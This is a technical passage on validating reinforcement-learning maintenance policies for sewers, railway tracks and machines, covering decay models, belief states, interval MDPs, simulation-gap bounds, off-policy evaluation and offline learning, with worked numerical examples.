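The exponential model's hazard is constant, so an old pipe is no more likely to get worse this year than a new one with the same damage. In the other two models, the hazard can rise with age. Jimenez-Roa and colleagues compared each model's predictions with a curve that was computed from the inspections and assumed no formula. The table gives the root-mean-square error in the predicted probability that a pipe is at a given level.

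| | Exponential | Gompertz | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| All levels together | 0.041 | 0.025 | 0.030 |
| Severity 2 | 0.070 | 0.037 | 0.036 |
| Severity 5 | 0.008 | 0.011 | 0.030 |
| Failed | 0.009 | 0.012 | 0.004 |

The Gompertz model has the lowest total error but the highest error for failure. The total depends mostly on the milder levels, where most pipes are, so it is a poor guide for checking a failure limit. The errors for failure range from 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points, about as large as a 1% limit.

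Jimenez-Roa and colleagues then trained one policy with PPO on the exponential model and another on the Gompertz model, for a pipe 40 metres long. Every six months the policy can wait, repair the damaged sections or replace the pipe for €24,560. A failure costs another €100,000. They tested both policies and three simple rules in a simulator that follows the Weibull model, running each 100 times for pipes that start at age 0, 25 and 50.

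The table shows the average cost in thousands of euros, with the average number of failures per pipe in parentheses. The study does not report failures, but they can be estimated from the costs and the share of each action. For example, the reactive rule replaces a pipe only after it fails, and each failure costs €124,560 in total, so an average cost of €48,600 means about 0.39 failures per pipe. The action shares imply that each run lasted about 50 years.

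| Policy | New pipe | Age 25 | Age 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on exponential decay | 51.3 (0.4) | 116.5 (0.9) | 156.8 (1.2) |
| Trained on Gompertz decay | 39.7 (0.3) | 78.7 (0.5) | 127.1 (0.9) |
| Repair according to condition | 51.3 (0.4) | 112.3 (0.8) | 110.7 (0.8) |
| Repair every ten years | 42.5 (0.3) | 78.9 (0.5) | 159.8 (1.1) |
| Replace after failure | 48.6 (0.4) | 135.8 (1.1) | 165.7 (1.3) |

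The policy trained on exponential decay never ordered a repair. For new pipes, it allowed as many failures as the reactive rule and also replaced some pipes that had not failed. The policy trained on Gompertz decay repaired pipes regularly, and more often as they aged. In the single runs described in detail, the Gompertz policy repaired a new pipe at about age 32, while the exponential policy replaced one at about 35. When the pipe was already 25 at the start, the exponential policy took no action until the pipe failed. When the pipe was 50 at the start, the Gompertz policy replaced it immediately, and the exponential policy replaced it at about 62.

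Under a constant hazard, a policy gains nothing by treating an old pipe differently, which may explain the neglect. But the evidence for a difference in cost is strong only for pipes aged 25, where the gap of about €38,000 is 2.8 standard errors, compared with 1.7 for pipes aged 50 and 1.1 for new ones. With only one trained policy per decay model, some of the difference may also come from chance in training. The Gompertz policy did no better than an untuned rule of repairing every ten years for pipes aged 25, and the condition-based rule, also untuned, had the lowest average cost for pipes aged 50.

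This was a fairly mild test of the gap between simulation and reality. All three models describe the same inspections, and the test simulator kept the training assumptions that repairs always work and that the sections of a pipe decay independently. A policy that does badly when only the decay formula changes is unlikely to cope with a real sewer, but a good result doesn't show how the policy would perform if those other assumptions were wrong.

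### Inspection error and belief states

The sewer policies received the exact condition of every section. Real inspectors make mistakes, so an operator has to act on an uncertain estimate of the asset's condition. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models this uncertainty. It adds to an MDP the probability of each inspection result for each true condition.

The policy can then base its decisions on a belief state, a list of the probabilities that the asset is in each condition. After an action $a$ and an inspection result $z$, Bayes' rule updates the belief $b$:

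$$
b'(s') = \frac{P(z \mid s')\,\sum_{s} P(s' \mid s,a)\,b(s)}{P(z \mid b,a)}.
$$

The sum predicts the condition from the previous belief, the factor before it accounts for the inspection result, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose that the three-state asset was certainly good a year ago, so that it is now worn with probability 0.2. An inspector who is right 90% of the time reports that it is worn. The probability that it really is worn is

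$$
\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1} = 69\%.
$$

A second independent report of wear would raise the probability that the asset is worn to 95%. If inspectors are right only 70% of the time, the correct probability after the first report is 37%. A simulator with the wrong inspection error therefore gives the policy the wrong probability, and the policy may order a repair that the asset probably does not need.

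Belief states are continuous, so the exact check with COOL-MC does not apply to them directly. The approver can instead estimate the failure probability by simulation if the simulated inspections contain realistic errors.

### A policy for many possible railway tracks

When several decay rates are plausible given the data, a developer can prepare the policy for all of them. *Bridging POMDPs and Bayesian decision making for robust maintenance planning* (Arcieri, Hoelzl and colleagues, 2022) does this for Swiss railway tracks. Its data are the railway's repair logs and 62 series of 20 roughness measurements each, taken by measuring trains about twice a year from 2008 to 2018. The model has four hidden conditions, from very good to very bad, and three actions: do nothing, tamp the ballast by packing the stones under the track (at a cost of 50), or renew the track bed (2,050 to 4,050). A track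 in very bad condition costs 8,000 per half-year.

Arcieri and colleagues computed a distribution of transition probabilities compatible with the data, rather than one best estimate of each, and drew 12,000 complete sets of parameters from it. The best action often differed between sets. Even for a track known to be in very good condition, tamping was the best choice in 47% of them. For a track in bad condition, tamping had the lowest average cost over all sets, but a planner that used only the mean parameters chose renewal.

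Arcieri and colleagues then simulated 25 years under each policy 100,000 times, drawing a new set of parameters for every run. The policy optimized over all sets cost 14,526 on average and the one based on the mean parameters cost 14,478, a difference that chance could easily explain. Five policies, each based on a single set, cost between 14,590 and 16,497. Optimizing over the whole distribution and using the mean therefore both protected the operator from choosing an unlucky set.

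Arcieri, Hoelzl and colleagues (2023) later trained neural networks for the same tracks in *POMDP inference and robust solution via deep reinforcement learning*. They used domain randomization, which means training on many versions of the simulator with different parameters, and drew a new set of parameters from the inferred distribution for each episode. They gave the network the belief state as input and trained it to find a single policy that worked well on average. The table gives average costs over 100,000 runs.

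| Policy | Parameters fixed at their means | New parameters in every run |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy when the condition is visible | 13,315 | 13,374 |
| Conventional planner using the belief state | 14,374 | 14,526 |
| Network trained on the means | 14,677 | 14,901 |
| Network trained with domain randomization | – | 14,648 |

Domain randomization lowered the average cost by 253, or 1.7%. With standard errors of 38 and 39, the difference is too large to be explained by chance in the test runs. It could still be due to chance in training, since Arcieri and colleagues trained each network only twice and kept the best version. The planner still had a lower average cost than either network. Even with fixed parameters, not knowing the true condition raised the planner's cost by about 8%, far more than the reduction from domain randomization.

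The most expensive run cost 168,600 with domain randomization and 205,100 without it. This difference is weak evidence for an approver, because the most expensive of 100,000 runs depends largely on luck. Even the best policy with full information had a run that cost 190,450, more than any run with domain randomization. The probability that a track reaches very bad condition would be more useful, but neither study reports it.

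The approver should also ask how the program computes the beliefs. The published algorithm sets the initial belief from the same parameters that drive the simulated track, and it appears to use them for later updates too. If so, the network trained with domain randomization always received beliefs based on the correct decay rates, which a railway does not know.

### When estimates replace the true values

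*Maintenance Optimization for Asset Networks with Unknown Degradation Parameters* (Verleijsdonk, Drent and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of losing such information. The machines in the study wear in sudden steps, and each new component has its own rate of steps and typical damage per step. The policy receives these two values in the simulator but only estimates of them in operation, which improve as the component ages. Verleijsdonk and colleagues also trained policies on the estimates from the start, together with the component's age and the number of steps so far, which indicate how reliable the estimates are.

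The real data came from the filaments of 52 X-ray tubes in hospital scanners. The wear model was fitted to ten tubes, and the other 42 were kept for testing. Under the simple rule in the table, a component is replaced once its wear passes a fixed level, or earlier if another machine needs work anyway. The costs in the table are discounted.

| Setting | True values | Estimates in operation only | Estimates in training too | Simple rule |
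|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example, mild variation | 21.52 | 21.71 | 21.71 | 22.65 |
| Invented example, more variation | 18.10 | 18.38 | 18.34 | 19.74 |
| X-ray model, 1 machine | 2.90 | 3.77 | 2.96 | 3.15 |
| X-ray model, 2 machines | 10.47 | 12.53 | 10.60 | 11.38 |
| X-ray model, 5 machines | 23.51 | 28.19 | 24.20 | 26.41 |
| Held-out tubes, 1 machine | – | 6.16 | 4.28 | 4.72 |
| Held-out tubes, 2 machines | – | 16.62 | 13.68 | 14.34 |
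| Held-out tubes, 5 machines | – | 39.66 | 31.44 | 33.51 |

Replacing the true values with estimates worsened the trained policy's results by 1% to 2% in the invented examples and by 20% to 30% in the X-ray model, where the policy became worse than the simple rule. The damage per step hardly varied between components in the invented examples but varied considerably between X-ray tubes. Verleijsdonk and colleagues suggest that a few untypical early observations can make a healthy tube appear to be wearing out quickly and trigger a premature replacement. A policy trained on the true values has not learned to allow for errors in the estimates.

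The approver needs to list every input the policy receives in training and check whether the operator will have it, at the same accuracy, on the day of the decision. If any input will be missing or less accurate, the developers should retrain the policy with the information the operator will have.

Results on the held-out tubes also measure the simulation gap directly. With one machine, a policy that waits for failure cost 11.07 in the model and 11.27 on the real tubes, so Verleijsdonk and colleagues' conclusion that the fitted model generalizes well holds for that policy. But the simple rule cost 50% more on the real tubes than in the model, and about 26% more with two or five machines. Waiting for failure has a cost that depends only on how long tubes last, which the model evidently predicts well, while the cost of replacing tubes just before failure depends on how they wear near the end.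 Real tubes may wear faster at that stage than the model assumes, so that more of them fail before the next chance to replace them. Comparing only average lifetimes would not have revealed this problem.

### Computing the failure probability over ranges

Domain randomization lowers the average cost, but a safety requirement usually has to hold for the real asset's parameters. The three-state asset has a 0.38% chance of failing within three years if 1% of repairs end in failure, and a 1.50% chance if 4% do. If both rates are equally likely, the average of 0.94% meets a 1% limit, but there is a 50% chance that the real asset's failure probability exceeds that limit.

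An interval MDP gives each transition probability a range. From these ranges, a model checker computes the highest and lowest failure probabilities of a fixed policy. To find the highest, it first gives each possible next state its minimum probability. It then assigns the remaining probability to the states in order, starting with the one most likely to lead to failure and filling each to its maximum before moving to the next.

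For example, suppose that a good asset becomes worn with a probability between 0.15 and 0.25. A repair restores a worn asset with a probability between 0.85 and 0.95, leaves it worn with 0.02 to 0.12, and ends in failure with 0.01 to 0.04. The three minimums for a repair add up to 0.88. Of the remaining 0.12, failure takes 0.03 and "worn" takes 0.09, so the worst case is 0.85, 0.11 and 0.04. The highest failure probabilities are then

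$$
\begin{aligned}
x_1(\text{worn}) &= 0.04,\\
x_2(\text{worn}) &= 0.04 + 0.11 \times 0.04 = 0.0444,\\
x_2(\text{good}) &= 0.25 \times 0.04 = 0.01,\\
x_3(\text{good}) &= 0.75 \times 0.01 + 0.25 \times 0.0444 = 1.86\%.
\end{aligned}
$$

The same calculation with the most favorable values gives 0.28%. A policy that meets its limit at the upper end meets it for every combination of values within the ranges. A robust MDP also uses this worst case to choose the policy, by selecting the actions with the best worst-case result. Arcieri and colleagues use "robust" in a less strict sense, for policies that perform best on average.

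The upper bound is cautious because it assumes that decay is at its fastest and repairs are at their least reliable in every year. That combination may be very unlikely given the data, so an owner who requires the upper bound to meet the limit may pay for maintenance that the assets do not need. One compromise is to compute the failure probability separately for each of several thousand parameter sets, such as those from the railway study, and require that 95% of these probabilities meet the limit.

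Narrow ranges require a lot of data. If 10 of 500 repairs ended in failure, the 95% confidence interval for the probability that a repair ends in failure runs from about 1% to 3.7%. With the other values as in the original example, the three-year failure probability is then between 0.4% and 1.4%, so 500 documented repairs are too few to determine whether the policy meets a 1% limit. At the same observed rate, determining that would take roughly 1,700 repairs.

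### Putting a bound on the gap

Another method measures the gap between two models and adds it to the check as a margin. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, did this for a small wheeled robot. They compared a simple mathematical model with a detailed simulator that includes random disturbances. For a robot in state $x$ that receives control input $u$, let $f_i$ be the simple model's prediction of one coordinate after a single time step, such as the robot's position from left to right, and let $m_i$ be the detailed simulator's average result. The simulation-gap function $\gamma$ bounds the difference between the two for every state and input:

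$$
|m_i - f_i| \le \gamma_i(x,u).
$$

To find $\gamma$, they ran both models for one time step from a grid of states, with 1,000 repetitions in the detailed simulator. They fitted the smallest function that covered the observed differences, then added one margin for states between the grid points and another for the limited number of repetitions. The first margin is valid only if neither model changes too abruptly from one state to the next, and the second requires a limit on the variance of the disturbances. They then designed a controller for the simple model that works for any error up to $\gamma$.

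An earlier controller, whose gap function ignored randomness, hit an obstacle in 44 of 1,000 runs in the detailed simulator. The new controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs. The formal guarantee is weaker than these results suggest, because it covers only the average path, with a stated confidence of 95.95%. That figure also needs checking, because the formula gives a confidence of 79% for each position coordinate at the stated margins of 0.01, and the reported 99.2% matches margins of 0.05. The proof also treats one state and input at a time, and a guarantee for all of them together would normally require more runs.

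A simpler bound applies to maintenance models with discrete ratings. Suppose that, for every state and action, the model's yearly transition probabilities can be made to match the real ones by moving at most a share $d$ of the probability from some next states to others. The real probability of failure within $T$ years then differs from the computed one by at most $T \times d$. If a policy has a computed 20-year failure probability of 0.5% and the limit is 1%, the bound guarantees that the policy meets the limit only if $d$ is at most 0.025 percentage points a year, and few owners know their decay rates that precisely.

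Weighting the error by how often the policy visits each state gives a more useful estimate. In the three-state example, changing the outcomes of a repair from 0.08 and 0.02 to 0.06 and 0.04 moves 0.02 of the probability, so the simple bound over three years is 6 percentage points. But only a worn asset needs repair, and the expected number of repairs in three years is about 0.38. Multiplying this number by 0.02 gives 0.75 percentage points, close to the actual increase of 0.74. The approver can use the same reasoning to decide where to collect data first, starting with the transitions that the policy often relies on and that lead towards failure.

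Both bounds require something to compare the model with. Sangeerth and colleagues measured the model's distance from a more detailed simulator and list measurements on real systems as future work. If that simulator contains the same wrong assumption as the simple model, the assumption adds nothing to the measured gap.

### What an assumed range leaves uncovered

A range covers only the quantities someone chose to vary. The Swiss railway studies used a range of transition probabilities but assumed that these stay constant over time and that tracks are independent. Arcieri and colleagues note that estimating rates that change over time would need much more data. If heavier traffic raised a decay rate by 2% a year, then within five years the actual rate would be outside a range of 10% either side of today's value.

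Assumptions can also shape a range that seems to come from data. Before analyzing the railway data, Arcieri and colleagues assumed that the probability of deterioration after a repair was close to zero, and it stayed close to zero in the results. The 62 series may have been too few to change it. The assumption is a reasonable way to stabilize the estimates, but an owner who worries about botched repairs should not take the narrow range as evidence that they are rare.

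The most dangerous omission is an event that the model treats as impossible. In the three-bridge model, ratings can drop only one level a year, so varying the decay probabilities by 10% or even 50% would never produce a collapse like that of the Fern Hollow Bridge. The sewer model is better here because a pipe can fail from any level of damage.

The bridge model could allow for sudden failures by adding a small yearly probability of collapse from every rating. If that probability were 1 in 10,000 per bridge, an illustrative figure, the three bridges would have a 0.6% chance of a sudden collapse over 20 years. A 1% limit for the network would then leave about 0.4 percentage points for collapses from gradual decay, which the policy can control.

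## Testing the policy on operating records before it acts

An approver still has to trust that an assumed range, however wide, contains the real value. An operator can avoid relying on that assumption by using its own records. The records contain the outcomes of the incumbent policy's decisions, including some that the new policy, the candidate, would also have made. Off-policy evaluation uses these decisions and their outcomes to estimate how the candidate would have performed, before it controls any asset. Taufiq (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making*, compares this to a doctor who judges a new treatment from the records of patients on the standard one, because a trial would be too expensive or unethical.

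### Reweighting the incumbent's decisions

Suppose 1,000 worn assets like the one in the three-state example need one decision each. The incumbent policy repairs a worn asset with probability 0.1, and the candidate would repair it with probability 0.5. In the records, the incumbent repaired 100 assets, of which 2 failed, and left 900 alone, of which 90 failed. Overall, 9.2% of the assets failed.

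The candidate would have repaired five times as many assets. Each repaired asset in the records therefore counts as 0.5/0.1 = 5 assets, and each unrepaired one as 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. The estimate for the candidate is

$$
\frac{2 \times 5 + 90 \times 0.5/0.9}{1000} = 6.0\%.
$$

The model also gives 6%, since 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.06. But the estimate did not require the failure probabilities 0.02 and 0.1, because they are the same under both policies and cancel out of the ratio. A wrong decay model therefore cannot affect the estimate.

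Over a series of decisions, called a trajectory, the weights multiply. Let $\pi$ be the incumbent, $\tilde\pi$ the candidate and $c_t$ the cost at step $t$. Then

$$
\rho_{0:t} = \prod_{i=0}^{t} \frac{\tilde\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}, \qquad
J_C(\tilde\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma_c^t\, \rho_{0:t}\, c_t\right],
$$

where $J_C(\tilde\pi)$ is the candidate's expected cost, $\gamma_c$ is the discount factor for costs and the average runs over the incumbent's trajectories. This is per-decision importance sampling. It multiplies each cost only by the weights of decisions made up to that step, because later decisions cannot have caused it. If a failure costs 1, everything else costs 0 and nothing is discounted, the result is the failure probability.

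The multiplication is also the method's main weakness. One repair has a weight of 5, so three in a row have a weight of 125. The incumbent repairs three times in a row in only one trajectory in 1,000. If that trajectory ends in failure, it adds 12.5 percentage points to the estimate.

A common rule of thumb is to divide the number of trajectories by their average squared weight. By this rule, 1,000 trajectories with three decisions each contain about as much information as 47 trajectories from the candidate policy. With ten decisions each, they contain less information than one trajectory from that policy. Taufiq notes that capping the weights reduces this variance but can bias the estimate.

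### From an estimate to a decision

An approver needs an upper limit on the candidate's cost as well as an estimate. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) proposes a five-step test called Dejavu that provides this limit.

1. A safe incumbent runs the real system, and the operator records its trajectories.
2. Developers train a candidate in the simulator, starting from the incumbent, and then freeze it. During training, a penalty for departing from the incumbent keeps the weights small.
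3. The program calculates each recorded trajectory's weighted cost, with the cumulative weight capped at a fixed value $\rho_{\max}$.
4. From these costs it derives an upper confidence bound on the candidate's real expected cost and adds an allowance for costs after the end of the recorded trajectories.
5. If the total is within the limit, the candidate replaces the incumbent. Otherwise the operator collects more trajectories and checks again, until the candidate passes or the data budget runs out.

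The confidence bound comes from an imaginary betting game. To test whether the average cost could be as high as some value $m$, a gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets before each trajectory that its cost will be below $m$. With costs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the capital after trajectory $n$ is

$$
K_n = K_{n-1}\bigl(1 + \lambda_n (m - Y_n)\bigr),
$$

where $Y_n$ is the weighted cost and $\lambda_n$ the size of the bet. If the true average is $m$, the bets gain nothing on average, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. A capital of 20 is therefore enough to rule out $m$ with 95% confidence. The upper bound is the point above which the gambler has ruled out every value.

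Because the 5% covers the whole game, the operator can check the result after each batch and stop as soon as the candidate passes. The 3/n rule does not allow this because it requires a fixed number of runs.

### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee depends on four assumptions. One is that costs have a known maximum, which is easy to arrange when a failure counts as 1. Another is that the first incumbent policy is safe, either by construction or according to a separate test on its own records.

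The candidate policy must not depend on the records used to test it. Developers violate this condition if they calibrate their simulator on those records or adjust the next candidate after seeing how narrowly the last one failed. As a simple precaution, the approver can withhold the test records and scores from the developers.

The remaining assumption is that the cumulative weight never exceeds the cap. If it does, capping lowers the weighted cost and makes the candidate look safer than it is. The uncapped weights average 1, so if the capped weights average less than 1, some weights exceeded the cap. The capped weights averaged 0.80, 0.92 and 0.98 in Tangri and Calliess's three experiments, so the assumption did not fully hold in any of them.

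Under their formula for the largest possible error, capping could hide a cost of up to 20, four times the limit of 5, if the average were 0.80 at every step of the first experiment. The actual error was probably much smaller, because the worst case requires the maximum cost wherever the cap applies. An approver should still ask for this average and question any result where it is clearly below 1.

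Tangri and Calliess also assume that trajectories are independent, that they start from a fixed distribution of states, and that the environment does not change. They acknowledge that many continuously operating systems don't meet these conditions.

### Dividing the error budget over repeated tests

If an operator tested a new candidate every year with a 5% chance of error each time, an unsafe one would probably pass eventually. Dejavu therefore divides one error budget, such as 5%, among all present and future tests. The first test gets a quarter of it, or 1.25%. If the first candidate fails, the second test gets 0.63% and the third 0.21%. The operator can reuse the records already collected for these later tests.

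If the first candidate passes, its 1.25% carries over to the next test, which gets 1.81% in total. The 1.25% can be reused because a test that approved a safe candidate made no error. However, data collection restarts, since the new records must come from the new incumbent. The probability that any policy ever deployed exceeds the cost limit is then at most 5% plus the probability that the first incumbent was unsafe.

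### Three benchmark experiments

Tangri and Calliess tested the method on three standard reinforcement-learning tasks. In each, a second simulation with different parameters took the place of the real system, which they call the production environment. They deliberately made the training simulator optimistic.

| | HalfCheetahVelocity | PointGoal | IcyLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Run forward fast | Reach a target | Cross a frozen lake |
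| Event that costs 1 | Speed above 3.21 m/s | Entering a hazard area | Stepping on an icy tile |
| Limit on expected cost | 5 | 8 | 1.4 |
| Main difference in production | 10–30% higher gain | Same, plus a delay of one step | 30–40% success probability instead of 50% |
| Steps per episode | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Production steps used | 9.57 million | 8.65 million | 0.80 million |

Each experiment used 20 random seeds and allowed a total error probability of 10%, including 2.5% for the initial policy. Dejavu stayed within this error probability in all three tasks and earned more reward than the other methods that stayed safe. An older method, high-confidence policy improvement, used about as much production data but hardly improved on its starting policy. A method that trained directly in the production environment earned the most reward, but it often deployed policies that exceeded the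 limit.

The other safe method, SPiDR, uses domain randomization with a penalty where the simulators disagree. It earned less reward and trained without production data, although the developers used production runs to tune its penalty for each task.

The amount of data matters most for maintenance. In the running task, Dejavu used the equivalent of about 9,600 full episodes per seed, which a bridge owner cannot produce as quickly as a computer can.

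### Why a bad simulator costs data but not safety

Dejavu uses the simulator only to produce candidate policies. The confidence bound depends on the records and the two policies' action probabilities, so no simulator error can raise an unsafe candidate's chance of passing above the error budget.

A poor simulator does make it harder to find a candidate that passes. If the simulator underestimates decay, the candidate's real cost will be closer to the limit than its developers expect. Let $s$ be the distance between the two, which Tangri and Calliess call the slack. When the cap does not distort the weights and costs after the recorded period are negligible, the average number of trajectories needed for a pass is at least

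$$
2 \ln\frac{1}{\alpha}\;\max\left(\frac{1}{\kappa}\Bigl(1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{s^2}\Bigr),\; \frac{\Gamma}{s}\right),
$$

where $\alpha$ is the test's share of the error budget, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the weighted cost, and $\Gamma$ is the highest possible weighted cost minus the limit. The factor $\kappa$ is close to 1 when the limit is small compared with that highest cost. Halving the slack at least doubles this minimum, and can quadruple it when the weighted costs vary widely. If the candidate's real cost is above the limit, the slack is negative, and more data will not help it pass.

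An operator could therefore waste years collecting records to test candidate policies from a bad simulator, while the existing policy continued to run. Checking the simulator is still worthwhile because it can rule out such candidates before the operator starts collecting records.

### Why threshold rules leave gaps in the records

Tangri and Calliess do not discuss maintenance, so the following assessment of how their method would work there, including the calculations, does not come from their paper.

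Most incumbent policies in maintenance are fixed rules. If the rule is to repair every bridge when its rating drops to 4, the records contain no bridge left unrepaired at 4. The weight for waiting would have zero in its denominator, so no number of records can evaluate a candidate that sometimes waits at 4. The method works only where the candidate makes the same decisions as the fixed rule, so the operator learns nothing new from it.

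The owner could randomize the incumbent's decisions, but only between actions that engineers consider equally acceptable, such as repairing a bridge rated 5 this year or next. If the incumbent picks the candidate's preferred action only 10% of the time, one such decision has a weight of 10 and two have a combined weight of 100. With an even split, each decision has a weight of 2, and three have a combined weight of only 8. But half of all decisions in these cases would then depart from the old rule.

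Real maintenance decisions vary because engineers use judgement and budgets change. This variation helps test the policy only if the records contain everything that influenced the decisions, an assumption Taufiq calls "no unmeasured confounding". In the earlier example of 100 bridges rated 4, engineers repaired the 20 that decayed fastest, for reasons the records may not show.

A candidate policy that receives only the rating might wait on all 100 bridges. The incumbent appears to wait with probability 0.8, so each unrepaired bridge gets a weight of 1/0.8. This gives an estimate that 5% of the bridges would drop a level this year, when the real share would be 10%. More records of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

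### How many years of records a test would need

The smallest possible data requirement is easy to calculate. Assume that no recorded trajectory contains a failure, that each can contain at most one, and that the weights never exceed 10. The limit is a failure probability of 1%, and the approver wants 95% confidence. The weighted cost then lies between 0 and 10, so scaling it to the range from 0 to 1 turns the limit into 0.001. Each trajectory without a failure multiplies the gambler's capital by at most about 1.001, and the capital has to reach 20:

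$$
1.001^n = 20 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \approx 3{,}000.
$$

This is the 3/n rule with an extra factor of 10 for the weights. Tangri and Calliess limit each bet to half its maximum size, which doubles the number to about 6,000. If the test gets only a quarter of a 5% budget, as the first test does, the number rises to about 8,800.

Most candidates have some risk, and they need more data. The table shows the least data they need on average under Tangri and Calliess's formula, if every recorded failure has a weight of 10 and the test may use the full 5%.

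| Candidate's real failure probability | Slack below the 1% limit | Trajectories needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 points | 6,000 |
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 12,000 |
| 0.8% | 0.2 | 120,000 |
| 0.9% | 0.1 | 540,000 |

If the simulator predicts 0.5% and the real figure is 0.9%, the test needs 45 times as much data as the developers planned for.

For the three-bridge network, one trajectory lasts 20 years, so even 3,000 of them would take 60,000 years of operation. An owner of many small assets can collect trajectories faster. Breda's 25,727 sewer pipes could supply enough in a single 20-year period, but only if the pipes failed independently and the incumbent policy, traffic and climate stayed the same throughout.

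One-year trajectories would give an answer sooner. A limit of 1% over 20 years corresponds to about 0.05% a year, and testing that takes at least 60,000 pipe-years, or a little over two years in Breda. But a one-year test counts only failures in the first year after each decision. A policy that puts off repairs could easily pass, because most of the harm comes later.

Limiting the weights to 10 also limits how far the candidate can depart from the incumbent. If the two differ in all 20 yearly decisions, the weight of each decision can average at most 1.12. Where the incumbent repairs with a probability of 0.5, the candidate could then repair with a probability of at most about 0.56, so the operator would wait decades for approval of a small change.

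The method is more practical for frequent events and short-lived equipment. Testing whether an asset has at most a 10% chance of reaching poor condition would take about 300 trajectories in the best case. A factory with hundreds of identical pumps that wear out within months could collect that many. The test could detect a policy that lets equipment deteriorate, but passing it would not establish that failures are rare.

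### Combining simulations with a few real trials

Another approach reduces the number of real trials by combining them with many simulated ones. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, present a method called SureSim that corrects the simulator's average error. They run the policy in $n$ real situations and in simulated copies of the same situations, plus $N$ further simulations. With $Y_i$ as the real result and $f_i$ as the simulated one, the estimate is

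$$
\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n+N}\sum_{i=1}^{n+N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (Y_i - f_i).
$$

The first term is the average over all simulations, and the second corrects it by the average difference between reality and simulation in the paired trials. If the simulations predict a failure rate of 4%, and 50 paired trials contain three real failures and two simulated ones, the correction is 2 percentage points and the estimate is 6%. SureSim also computes a confidence interval that is valid for a limited number of trials.

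Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them down. In one experiment with 60 paired trials, real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72. Adding 700 simulations narrowed the interval from 0.187 to 0.16, which would otherwise have taken over 25% more real trials. For a second policy, with a correlation of 0.59, the saving was just over 20%. When the correlation was close to zero, the simulations did not help.

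Rare failures are a difficult case for this method, because the simulator has to predict which assets will fail. If 1,000 identical pipes each have a 1% chance of failure and the simulator correctly predicts 1% for every one, subtracting 0.01 from each real result leaves the variance of the results unchanged, so the interval would not become narrower. SureSim would save trials only if some pipes were much more likely to fail than others and the simulator could predict which ones.

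Exact pairs are also hard to create for an old bridge. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) avoids them with a betting game similar to Dejavu's. Before each real trial, several simulators predict the mean and variance of the result, and the program sets its bet from their combined prediction. It then gives more weight to the simulators that predicted the result well. The gambler's capital depends only on real results, so the confidence interval is valid even if every simulator is wrong. In synthetic and real robot tests, the intervals were about 52% narrower than those of other methods, and about 32% narrower with at most 30 trials.

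Good simulators cannot replace the minimum number of real trials, because a bet may never risk more than the whole capital, which limits how fast the capital can grow. With 30 real trials and no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate cannot fall below 9.5%. A bound of 1% requires about 300 real trials without a failure, the same number the 3/n rule gives.

Both methods also require the new policy to control the real system during those trials. This is acceptable for a robot arm that might drop a toy, but in maintenance the approver wants the evidence before the policy makes its first real decision. If the policy's failure probability were 5%, 300 trials would produce about 15 failures, and each trial would last as long as the planning horizon. These methods are better suited to trial operation, after other checks have justified letting the policy act on a few assets.

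### Learning a policy from maintenance records

Developers can also use records to train a policy without a simulator, which is called offline reinforcement learning. The policy then learns from the operator's experience, but the same gaps in the records still affect it. Three studies show this benefit and this limitation, although all three used simulated data for training.

Khorasgani, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *An Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning for Maintenance Decision-Making*, used NASA's simulated sensor data for jet engines. The data contained no maintenance, so they inserted repairs at random and assumed each one made the engine as good as new. The reward was 1 for each cycle an engine ran, −25 for a repair and −250 for a failure. They trained a network to predict which action had preceded a given future reward, then chose actions by giving the network a high future reward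 as input.

On ten test engines that ran to failure, never repairing earned an average reward of −135.7. A simple rule based on estimated remaining life earned 82.7, and perfect foresight would have earned 88.3. The learned policy did better than the simple rule on a second set of engines, but this is weak evidence that it prevents failures, because those records stop before the engines fail and never repairing earned 96 there. The policy's behaviour also depends on how high a reward the user requests, and it performed worse when the request was far above anything in the training data. An approver should require the requested reward to be fixed along with the network.

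Bukhsh, Molegraaf and Jansen (2023), in *A maintenance planning framework using online and offline deep reinforcement learning*, studied maintenance planning for 16 water pipes over 100 years. They first trained a DQN policy in a simulator and saved the 100,000 decisions it made during training. They then trained a second policy only on these data, using conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated value of actions that the data do not support. This keeps the policy from choosing an action merely because the data contain no bad outcomes for it.

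The offline policy ordered 89 replacements, compared with 122 for the DQN policy, and had the lowest cost of all the policies tested. The DQN policy had the lowest failure probability, so an operator whose main concern is safety might still prefer it.

The results depended more on how the data was collected than on how good the recorded decisions were. Decisions recorded while DQN was still training and trying different actions gave good results quickly. Random decisions gave comparable results after longer training. Decisions from the fully trained DQN policy, which served as the expert, gave poor results. Bukhsh and colleagues explain that an expert tries too few different actions for the program to learn what the alternatives would cost. The records of a well-run maintenance department are likely to show too few different actions as well.

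Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *Offline Learning of Maintenance Policies Using Reinforcement Learning and Historical Maintenance Data* with a single machine that fails when its wear exceeds 15. The best policy replaces the machine once an inspection finds wear of about 10.8. They trained policies on sets of only 100 decisions made under different rules.

| Source of the 100 decisions | Replacement threshold learned | Average cost | Above the best policy |
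|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice between waiting and replacing | 10.1 | 5.18 | 2.0% |
| Mixture of thresholds 8, 9, 13 and 14 | 10.3 | 5.16 | 1.6% |
| Threshold of 5, plus 25 artificial decisions | 8 | 5.79 | 14.0% |

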